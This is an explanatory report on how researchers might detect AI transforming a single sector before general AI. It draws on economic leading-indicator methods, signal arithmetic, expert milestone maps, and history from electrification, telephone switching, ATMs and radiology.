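# Early signs that AI is transforming a single sector before general AI arrives

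## What does it mean for AI to transform one sector before general AI arrives?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves at some kinds of work much faster than at others. It may therefore transform a single field, such as software, mathematics or drug discovery, years before any system can match people at nearly everything. Researchers and forecasters look for early signs of such a change in test scores, records of use, the time and cost of work, finished products, jobs, national statistics and market prices. These signs often conflict, partly because people use the word "transform" for anything from a popular chatbot to a second industrial revolution.

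As a working definition, AI has transformed a sector if the human labour or cost per unit of finished output falls by at least half within about five years, mainly because of AI. General AI means AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

### An invented sector, with numbers

An imaginary industry writes technical manuals for machines. Its 10,000 writers each work 1,600 hours a year and finish 200,000 manuals in total, so each manual takes 80 hours. Writers spend 30 of those hours drafting and the other 50 finding out how the machine works, testing the instructions on it and getting the manufacturer's approval.

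Suppose nine in ten writers start using AI every day, and the hours per manual fall from 80 to 74. The industry has adopted AI but has otherwise changed little. Or suppose AI lets the writers produce three times as many drafts, but the number of manuals that manufacturers accept rises only from 200,000 to 220,000. Labour per finished manual then falls by just 9%, to about 73 hours. Even an AI that did all the drafting would leave 50 hours of work per manual. To reach 40, AI would also have to reduce the time spent on research, testing or approval.

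At 40 hours per manual, labour has halved and the industry meets the definition, whether or not writers lose their jobs. If manufacturers keep buying 200,000 manuals, the industry needs only 5,000 writers, but if lower prices lead them to buy 400,000, it still needs all 10,000. Costs may fall by less than labour. At $50 an hour, 40 saved hours are worth $2,000, but an AI bill of $1,500 per manual would cancel most of that saving. The industry would still qualify, because the definition requires only that either labour or cost halve.

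The cause and the pace matter too. If manufacturers settled for thinner manuals, the unit of output would have changed, and AI would explain little of the drop in labour. Halving in five years means that labour per manual falls by about 13% a year, which few industries manage for long. The choice of one half is somewhat arbitrary but has a precedent. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in 50% or more of economically useful work. That threshold covered the whole economy, so one sector reaching one half is a far smaller event.

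### Narrow and broad transformation

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels of change from AI. Narrowly transformative AI could bring "practically irreversible" change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Practically irreversible means that no group could undo the change, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced it was. Transformative AI would reach most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

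The halving test is close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level but picks out different cases. It would miss nuclear weapons, which altered the calculations of great powers without halving the labour in a unit of anything. It would also miss AI surveillance, one of their examples, which might change policing permanently while police forces work as many hours as before. It would include the manual writers, whose upheaval most people would never notice. The test's advantage is that the ratio of labour to output can be measured, whereas irreversibility is hard to judge until long afterwards.

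The term "general AI" is also ambiguous. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, sorts its definitions into two groups: AI that is humanlike across a range of cognitive dimensions, and AI that can perform a range of economically valuable tasks. The definition above belongs to the first group and leaves out physical work. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner objects that this is already a large omission, since industries differ so much in how physical they are. General AI in this sense could exist while work on building sites stayed much the same.

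### From ability to employment: a chain of measures

Before AI can halve the labour in a sector, it has to become good at the work, people have to use it, and the work has to get quicker or cheaper. The sector then has to produce more or better finished results. Employers respond by changing whom they hire, sometimes in anticipation and often late. Each of these steps is measured differently.

- An ability measure records what AI can do in a test. GDPval, which *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes, sets AI 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.
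- A use measure records how much people and firms rely on AI. In slides on the spread of AI, Narayanan gives an early estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.
- A process measure records the time, cost or labour that a step takes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an online experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised professionals' average productivity, and the quality of their work, on writing tasks.
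- An output measure counts or grades finished results. In September 2026 Narayanan observed that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet ship products only moderately faster.
- An employment measure records hiring, headcount, hours or pay. The number of radiologists has grown, as Narayanan points out, in the decade since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the job would be all but extinct within five years.

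Many people can use AI without raising productivity much. Two in five adults were users, but from those few per cent of work hours the same slides derive a gain in labour productivity of only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Transformation also takes time. Factories needed about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, which is Narayanan's standard example of such delays. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new AI methods, the products firms build from them, and the adoption of those products move at different speeds, and that the large economic effects will take decades.

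The links in the chain don't have to come in a fixed order. Narayanan's slides pair each stage with a measure: benchmarks for new methods, uplift studies (trials of how much faster people work with a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that follows. Uplift studies are process measures, and in the slides they come before surveys of use. This order makes sense because a trial with a few hundred volunteers can show time saved long before an industry buys the tool, though savings across the whole industry can be measured only after they happen.

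### Why sectors change at different times

AI's abilities are uneven in ways that surprise people, which researchers call jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it by comparing models with people, in standard deviations from the human average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, or roughly the top 3% and the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so the weaker score rose much more than the stronger one. Morris and colleagues offer this only as a worked example, and it covers just two benchmarks and two superseded models, but it is a reason not to treat today's weak spots as permanent.

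Much of the pattern comes from how easily a computer can check the work. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five helpful conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Code with good tests does well by these criteria, while a new diet does badly because finding out whether it helps the general population takes years.

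Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, used a similar idea to build an index of the whole US economy. They had language models score 17,951 job tasks on eight properties, including how checkable the result is and how cheaply software can simulate the setting. The 43.9% of tasks that need a body scored zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2, and construction 7.6. Three different models produced very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97 between the main model and each of the others, but this agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right.

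The index separates trainability from exposure, which is usually estimated as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Power plant operators score high on trainability and low on exposure to language models, while musicians show the reverse. Trainability is not the only factor that matters, since a mistake at a power plant can be very expensive.

Narayanan points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it close to useless for unattended work. The benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined did not distinguish the two. The team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Sectors where people can easily catch and redo a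 bad result will tolerate unreliable agents much sooner than hospitals will.

Inputs also matter. A codebase is text, so a programmer can give a model all of it. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages grants at a university, which involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to call for an exception. The work is not very intellectually demanding, but little of what it requires exists in a form that can be pasted into a model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) builds an economic model on the related assumption that people learn more from a few examples while AI systems keep improving with vast numbers of them, so AI overtakes people first where task-specific data is plentiful. Toner also considers hostile settings an obstacle, because an enemy has every reason to try to trick a military system, while nobody is trying to trick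 a scientist's research assistant.

If a sector's results depend on physical work, the speed of that work limits how fast AI can transform the sector. Some materials laboratories can already mix and test compounds automatically, but other experiments need someone to build a part, find its flaws and build another. Drugs need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Regulation slows some sectors further by forbidding uses that are already technically possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, warn against treating such bottlenecks as fixed, because institutions can reform how they test drugs. Forecasters who rely on a regulatory delay are therefore also predicting political decisions.

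Unlike these obstacles, elastic demand, meaning that customers buy much more when the price falls, doesn't stop labour per unit from halving. But it can keep employment from falling, which makes the change hard to see in job numbers. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers grew. AI came near human quality in translation almost a decade ago, and the employment of translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan reads cases like these as evidence that AI amplifies workers instead of replacing them, which may well be true. But translator employment could be stable whether each translator works much as before or finishes twice as much, and we would have to count finished translations to know which is happening.

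Money also affects which occupations AI transforms first. Start-ups build imitation workplaces, with email inboxes and chat accounts, to train AI on office jobs. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that displacement depends partly on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building such an environment. AI is therefore more likely to displace workers first in large, well-paid occupations than in small ones it might learn just as easily.

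### Does the order matter?

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that early changes matter a great deal because they alter who holds power, what tools people have and how people think about AI, which in turn shapes later changes. It sketches three paths.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents drive growth across many sectors, fortunes grow and many people lose their jobs, and the intelligence explosion comes later. In an "epistemics first" scenario, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Institutions then have better judgement when more powerful systems arrive, or worse judgement if the tools mislead them.

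The best preparation depends on the path. On the silent path, it makes sense to prepare for automating safety research and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown. The turbocharged economy calls for legal and technical rules for AI agents, and for protecting the balance of power among people. If epistemics come first, it makes sense to find ways to tell which AI tools deserve trust, and to plan for more ambitious cooperation than governments could manage today. Forethought adds that people now have an advantage in working on the early changes, because they can predict those changes better than later ones, and because the people who work on the later changes will have far more AI labour.

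An opposing view is that AI may change little until it automates AI research, and then change everything at once. If so, most sectors would give no useful warning. Forethought identifies two beliefs behind the case for planning mainly around this scenario. The first is that progress towards general AI will be too fast for other technologies to develop and spread beforehand. Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to powering important changes, that technology seldom advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. The second is that people already worried about AI would have unusual influence in this scenario, because few others would be paying attention. Forethought replies that other scenarios offer leverage too, and that in practice people often seem poorly placed to help in this one. It does not call planning mainly around this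 scenario clearly wrong.

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports the reply for a different reason. Epoch AI, the research group that published it, argues that ordinary work across the economy, rather than research and development, will supply most of AI's economic value both before and after AI surpasses people. If so, firms would have good reason to automate other sectors early. But AI research could still be automated first, because it is digital, much of it is easy to score, and a laboratory can reorganise its own staff without waiting for customers or regulators.

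So the disagreement depends on how quickly industries adopt AI compared with how quickly AI research advances, and slow adoption could support either side. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that industries take decades to absorb AI, but research speeds up, general AI could arrive while most sectors are still reorganising. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in their own terms, left open both that radical change might come without a smaller transformation as a warning and that a smaller transformation might not lead to a larger one. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed warfare, but no broader technological transformation seems to have followed directly from them.

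## What makes an indicator both early and credible?

Economists have tested early warnings of recessions and recoveries since the 1930s, and of currency crises since the 1990s. They look for leading indicators, which are measurements that reliably change before an event. They judge each one by its lead time (how long before the event it changes) and its errors. Most of this method also applies to AI, although AI has a much shorter history.

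### How economists choose business-cycle indicators

Mitchell and Burns (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, first published in 1938, examined 487 series of American statistics to find which had reliably marked past recoveries. They first had to date the recoveries, which is hard because a recovery can take a year or more to spread through an economy. They chose the month around which the upturns in production, employment, prices and other activities clustered. An AI transformation would be at least as gradual, and we can date it to the point at which labour per unit has halved.

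Mitchell and Burns's ideal indicator would cover at least 50 years and lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months. It would move smoothly enough that each change of direction meant something, and widely enough for people to notice. There would also be good reason to expect it to keep behaving the same way. No series met this standard, but they kept 71 with fairly consistent timing. Even the best of the long series had sometimes turned late, so they thought it unsafe to rely on one series or a few. The list did well in its first live test, though that test covered only one recovery. The economy began to recover in June 1938, and according to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, the first signs appeared in the series they had picked as leading.

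Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, gave each series up to 100 points on each of six criteria and averaged the results. Four of the criteria restate the earlier ideal: a well-understood role in the economy, agreement with past cycles, consistent timing and smoothness. The other two are sound statistical methods and prompt publication. They point out that a series published five or six months late is of little use for deciding whether a turn is coming. Smoothness and promptness conflict, because people must watch a jumpy series for several months before they can trust a change in it, and averaging out the jumps usually causes a delay too.

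Figures published quickly are also often provisional. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that the latest annual revision lowered US industrial production, measured relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points. A revision of that size could create or erase an apparent early effect of AI.

Even an indicator with a long record can fail. The Conference Board, the business research group that compiles the best-known American leading index, projected in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) that a recession would start around the end of 2022 or early 2023. A year later, in *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, it still expected the economy to shrink in the middle of 2024. The group withdrew the signal only after the index had fallen for 23 months in a row, as Yardeni QuickTakes' *Leading Indicator Still Misleading* noted,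 while its index of current activity stood at a record high. Haver Analytics calculates that 40% of the series in the leading index in the 1980s and 1990s are no longer in it, so its long record is partly that of a different index. Measures of AI change even faster, since developers retire tests as soon as models master them.

### The signals approach to currency crises

*Leading indicators of currency crises*, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, replaced much of this judgement with a rule. It set a threshold for each indicator, such as export growth, and treated any crossing as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months.

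Edison (2000) rebuilt the system at the US Federal Reserve and described the steps in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* The first is to define a crisis. Edison combines the fall in a currency's value and the loss of the country's foreign reserves into one index of pressure, and counts a crisis when that index rises more than 2.5 standard deviations above the country's average. Thresholds also depend on each country's history. If the threshold for exports is the worst tenth of past months, Mexico crosses it when exports fall by 6.5% over a year, and Thailand when they fall by 4.5%.

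Every month then belongs in one of four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A | B |
| **No signal** | C | D |

The hit rate, A/(A+C), is how often the indicator signals when a crisis is coming, and the false-alarm rate, B/(B+D), is how often it signals when none is. Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate gives the noise-to-signal ratio. A perfect indicator has a ratio of 0. A ratio of 1 means signals are as common before quiet periods as before crises, so they carry no information. The researcher tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ratio.

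*Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The best monthly indicator of a currency crisis was the real exchange rate's distance from its trend, which shows whether a currency has become unusually expensive. Its ratio was 0.22, and a signal from it raised the probability of a crisis from about 27% to 62%. But it gave no warning before 42% of the crises. Real interest rates gave at least one signal before 89% of them, but with so many false alarms that a signal raised the probability by only 5.5 percentage points.

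Edison's version of the system showed vulnerabilities in Asian economies months before the July 1997 crisis. But it also often missed crises or predicted ones that never came, and Edison recommends it as a diagnostic tool to supplement ordinary country analysis, not replace it.

### What a signal does to the probability

Suppose that 5% of sectors will transform within five years, and that an indicator has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 sectors, 50 will transform, and the indicator flags 35 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that won't. So 35 of the 130 flagged sectors, or about 27%, will transform. That is more than five times the base rate, but a flagged sector will still probably not transform.

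The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. A signal multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 7, which gives 7 to 19, or 27% again. This multiplier is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. For the real exchange rate, it is 1/0.22, or about 4.5, which raises a 27% chance of a currency crisis to about 63%, almost exactly what Reinhart and colleagues found in their data.

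The base rate matters as much as the indicator. For banking crises, which are rarer, a signal from the real exchange rate raised the probability only from about 10% to 24%. The indicator was somewhat noisier for these crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35, but even a ratio of 0.22 would have raised the probability to only about 33%. It is probably rarer still for a whole sector to be transformed within five years, so most single alarms about it are likely to be false.

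If a second indicator has the same hit and false-alarm rates and is independent of the first, it signals in 70% of the 35 sectors that will transform and in 10% of the 95 that won't. That leaves 24.5 correct double signals and 9.5 false ones, which raises the probability of transformation to about 72%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, it signals in all 130 sectors and the probability stays at 27%. Most real pairs fall between these two cases. For example, if the second indicator confirms 80% of the correct signals and 40% of the false ones, the probability after both signals is about 42%.

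Two indicators are independent if a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Two news reports about the same survey are clearly not independent. Job advertisements and headcount may not be either, because a rise in interest rates can reduce both even if AI has no effect. Test scores and audited hours per manual are more likely to be independent than two surveys that ask the same managers how much time AI saves. This is a good reason to follow Mitchell and Burns in watching many kinds of activity, since a long list of closely related series adds little.

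An indicator that doesn't signal is also evidence. If the first indicator signals and an independent second one doesn't, the probability falls back to about 11%, so reporting only the indicators that moved exaggerates the case.

### Earlier warnings bring more false alarms

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but it also picks up more ordinary fluctuations. Suppose the imaginary manual writers' hours per manual were steady before AI and then fell by 13% a year, halving in five years. An alarm set at a 10% fall would go off with the first year's figures, four years before the halving, while one set at 30% would go off with the third year's figures, two years before it.

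The table gives invented but plausible error rates for an economy made up of such sectors, again with a base rate of 5%. A signal counts as a hit only if it comes at least a year before the halving, so strict thresholds miss sectors where most of the fall happens at the end.

| Fall in labour per unit that sets off the alarm | Lead time at a steady 13% a year | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of transformation after a signal |
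|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 years | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| 20% | 3 years | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 2 years | 50% | 2% | 57% |

The noise-to-signal ratio is best in the last row, although an alarm set there misses half the transformations. Something similar seems to have happened with the currency indicators. Edison tested thresholds that captured the most extreme 10% to 20% of values, and for more than half of the indicators the ratio was lowest at 10%, the strictest threshold tested.

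The right threshold depends on what people will do when it is reached. A 14% chance of transformation is enough to justify a better survey of working hours, which is cheap and does no harm if no transformation follows, but it is a poor reason to close a training college for manual writers. A government could sensibly use the 10% threshold for some decisions and the 30% threshold for others.

### What makes a measurement credible

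The arithmetic above depends on sound measurement. Suppose an AI company announces that its product drafted 60,000 technical manuals last year. That number means little without a denominator, such as all the manuals finished that year. For the halving test, the useful figure is hours worked per accepted manual, including hours spent on manuals that manufacturers sent back.

An indicator also needs a baseline from before AI. If hours per manual were already falling by 5% a year, they would have dropped from 80 to about 72 in two years anyway, so a drop to 70 would be only slightly faster than the existing trend. Researchers can rarely reconstruct such a baseline afterwards, so it makes sense to collect it now in sectors that AI has barely touched.

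A comparison group helps separate the effect of AI from causes that affect every firm. If hours fell from 80 to 68 at firms that use AI, and from 80 to 74 at similar firms whose customers forbid it, then AI probably accounts for about 6 of the 12 hours. This works only if the firms are otherwise similar, and they may not be, because customers who forbid AI may also make the most complicated machines.

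Someone without a stake in the result should check it. Edison's attempt to reproduce the work of Kaminsky and colleagues shows why, even though no one involved was selling anything. The same three indicators performed best. But in the original study, 13 of 14 indicators had given at least one warning before half or more of the crises, and in Edison's version only 7 did. Edison suggests that revised data and different treatment of missing months may explain such differences.

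The measure also has to stay accurate when people try to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." If a publisher pays a bonus for using AI, writers can run finished text through the tool to collect it. If it pays per accepted manual, they can split one long manual into three. AI developers have a similar incentive to train on questions like those in a famous test, which raises the score faster than it raises ability at real work. None of this requires dishonesty, since people put their effort where the reward is. Secret test questions and random audits help, as does relying on results that are hard to fake, such as a manual that a manufacturer has used for a year without complaints.

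A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a central bank acts on a signal and prevents a crisis, the signal counts as a false alarm. The same would happen if a profession saw signs of automation and persuaded its regulator to forbid the automation.

Finally, people should fix the threshold before they see the data. Someone who watches 14 independent indicators, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, has a 77% chance of seeing at least one signal even if the sector isn't going to change. They can then easily single out that indicator and find reasons to trust it. Choosing thresholds by searching past crises carries a similar risk, because the chosen threshold partly fits chance features of those crises. Kaminsky (2000) therefore judged combined indicators both on the data used to build them and on data outside that sample. Edison set thresholds on data up to April 1995 and then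 looked at the crises of 1997 to 1999.

### Mapping milestones with experts

Statistics like these describe work that people already do. For AI that doesn't exist yet, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes asking experts which advances would open the way to many others. It calls these advances canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an earlier article that suggested three canaries for AI in general: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. Conversational systems have since become ordinary, but we can't tell from a bare list what their arrival implies about the other two.

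Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. Researchers first interview specialists from several fields, asking only about what each knows at first hand. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human capacities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they look for "canaries", which are either milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

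Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on limitations that 25 experts had named in earlier interviews about AI at the level of an average adult. The resulting map suggested three canaries. One was flexible memory, which they expected to enable continual learning and the updating of old beliefs, among other things. But they drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion that is supposed to be the method's main strength, and they call the map "far from definitive". The map illustrates the method but is weak evidence about AI.

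The method may suit single sectors better than general AI, because people inside a sector know what slows their work. Cremer and Whittlestone describe how researchers could ask the people who run online political campaigns what limits their ability to manipulate voters, then map the advances in language technology that would remove those limits. The manual writers spend most of their hours on research, testing and approval, so one canary for their work might be AI that can test instructions on a real machine.

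The map doesn't include any estimate of time or error. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that one breakthrough might lead to the next too quickly for anyone to prepare, and that only trials can show how accurate the method is. They still favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they think watching a few harmless milestones is better than missing an important one. That seems right as long as the only response is to watch. They also warn that a good map of the capabilities AI lacks could help developers build them sooner.

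### Are there too few past transformations to learn from?

There is no large set of AI-transformed sectors to test indicators against, so any hit rate for an AI indicator is largely guesswork. Economists have a milder form of the same problem. The IMF (1999) observed that large data sets are typically not available for currency and banking crises, and Reinhart and colleagues think the small number of banking crises is one reason they are harder to predict than currency crises.

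The shortage of past transformations makes an indicator's hit rate much harder to estimate than its false-alarm rate. Suppose an indicator gave warning of three out of four past transformations. Its observed hit rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. False alarms are easier to study because many sectors have had no dramatic change. Ten false alarms in 100 such sectors give a rate of 10%, with an interval of about 5% to 18%. If we take the 10% as given, a signal would raise the probability of a transformation from a base rate of 5% to about 9% even at the low end of the hit-rate interval, and to about 34% at the high end.

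An indicator's false-alarm rate, which is how often it appears in sectors that aren't being transformed, limits how strong its evidence can be. Because no hit rate exceeds 100%, an indicator with a 10% false-alarm rate can raise the odds of a transformation at most tenfold, however well it did in the few transformations on record. Researchers can work out this limit from untransformed sectors before AI has transformed any.

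Related measurements can make up for a short record. When Moore and Shiskin wrote, data on the unemployment rate for married men covered only two downturns, and the rate had led them by 19 and 11 months, an average of 15. The total unemployment rate, which went back much further, suggested that the lead was real but typically closer to four months. Researchers could similarly check a new AI indicator against older series or earlier technologies, although AI may spread differently.

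Researchers can also study smaller events. In many occupations, the labour needed for a single task may halve long before the labour in any whole sector does. Researchers can check in each case whether test scores rose before use did, or whether use rose before time savings appeared. But these cases are not fully independent. The same few AI models reach every sector at about the same time, so twenty sectors that all change after one model's release are closer to one case than to twenty.

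When there are few past cases to go on, the explanation behind an indicator matters more. Moore and Shiskin would not give much weight to any series, however good its record, unless it represented an activity with a key role in the business cycle. A fall in hours per finished manual passes that test easily because it is part of what transformation means, and it would deserve attention even with no record. A rise in the number of writers who have tried a chatbot comes earlier, but only a record of past cases could show how often it leads to less labour per manual.

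## What did earlier transformations and false alarms look like beforehand?

AI's record is short, so the longest-running evidence on what changes first comes from older machines. Electric motors remade factory work and automatic exchanges eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, but both changes took decades. People also expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers' jobs and AI that reads medical scans to eliminate radiologists' jobs, but the numbers of tellers and radiologists grew for years.

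### Factory electrification

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how early adopters of electricity, from about 1883, replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Motors accounted for about 5% of factory horsepower in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 55% in 1919, according to the series Atack and Bateman compiled for *Power in manufacturing*.

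Productivity growth slowed while motors were taking over, then rose sharply in the 1920s. According to figures in Devine's article, output per hour of labour grew by about 1.9% a year in the two decades before 1899, 1.2% a year in the next two, and 5.6% a year from 1919 to 1929. A forecaster who took the spread of motors as a sign of an imminent boom would have been about twenty years early.

Factories electrified slowly because it didn't pay to replace plant that still worked, according to the economist Paul David, whom Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that the large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath a shaft, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.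 They could also alter one department without stopping the whole factory. Cheaper electricity after about 1914 and the investment boom of the 1920s made such factories worth building.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the faster productivity growth. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had new reason to use labour carefully. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but that could be higher wages, better motors or both, since each affected nearly every industry.

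A survey of how factories used their motors would have been more informative than a count of the motors. The same is likely true of AI, since a firm can add a chatbot without changing its procedures, much as a mill owner could attach a motor to an old shaft. Even electrification would not meet this report's test for transformation. Labour per unit of output fell by 42% in the 1920s but did not reach half its 1919 level until about 1937.

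### Telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. An inventor built the first automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, found no worthwhile savings when it tested such equipment in the early 1900s. In 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities and expected it to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

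Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay in adopting automatic switching to the other work that depended on operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. In big cities, telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which callers could tell an operator but couldn't dial until telephones had letters printed next to the digits. Automatic switching also saved little money in small towns.

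Each city's changeover, by contrast, was sudden. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that switched to dial by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not, using switch dates found by searching company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. But the telephone company typically needed two or three years beforehand to get regulatory approval, install equipment, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. Anyone who followed those preparations would have had good warning, presumably with few false alarms.

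National employment gave almost the opposite impression:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were young, white, American-born women | AT&T telephones on dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 134,630 | 68.5% | Very few |
| 1930 | 182,040 | 59.2% | 32% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 27.8% | 60% |

The number of telephone operators rose by 35% between 1920 and 1930, as dial service reached a third of AT&T's telephones. The share of operators who were young fell before the total did, which is one reason economists now look for effects of AI among young workers. But in 1930 the falling share was an ambiguous sign, because there were still more young operators than in 1920.

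Rising employment was part of the reason for automating. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so operators had to work increasingly complicated switchboards, and AT&T worried about running out of suitable recruits. In the cities that switched to automation, the number of young operators had been growing beforehand. Strong hiring is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe, at least where employers are automating because they can't hire enough people.

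This growth also makes the benefit of automatic switching hard to measure. Between 1902 and 1937, calls in the American telephone industry grew about sixfold and employment about fivefold, so labour per call fell by only around 17%. Labour per call might well have risen without automatic switching, so a before-and-after comparison would miss most of the effect.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

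The economist James Bessen collected the figures that made cash machines a standard example of automation without job losses. According to Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015), the United States went from 60,000 cash machines and 500,000 tellers in 1985 to 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002.

Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen's estimate that an average urban branch needed about 21 tellers before ATMs and about 13 afterwards, a drop of 38%. If every branch had followed that pattern, banks would have needed 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Lower costs encouraged banks to open more branches, but Bessen also credits deregulation and marketing. Lower costs alone may not always create enough demand to save the jobs.

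*Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that teller jobs fell by 15% between 2022 and 2023, and that banks have been closing branches largely because customers use digital services such as mobile cheque deposits. Someone who concluded from teller numbers in 2002 that the occupation had survived automation would have been right about cash machines but would have had no warning of this later decline.

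### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it "might be ten". The prediction rested on tests in which AI systems could already read medical images fairly well. Radiology also looked ideal for automation because its inputs are digital, much of the work is recognising patterns, and there are clear benchmarks.

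The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% over that time and that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) counts 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than in 2025. The share filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, but the number filled still rose by about 20.

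Hinton's forecast about ability has held up better than his advice about training. In 2025 he said that the prediction had been only about image analysis. For some kinds of image, AI may now be more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist. But radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out some procedures. AI also adds work, because it makes some mistakes that a person would not. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists, but will change their jobs* describes having to check a stream of decisions that are nearly all correct to catch the few that are wrong. If checking takes almost as long as reading the scan, even a very accurate system saves little time.

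Liability and regulation help keep that human check in place. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for a missed tumour, even if another person or an AI read the scan first, and regulators have mostly approved AI tools as aids to doctors. It is hard to say how much these rules matter on their own, since many hospitals might want a human check anyway.

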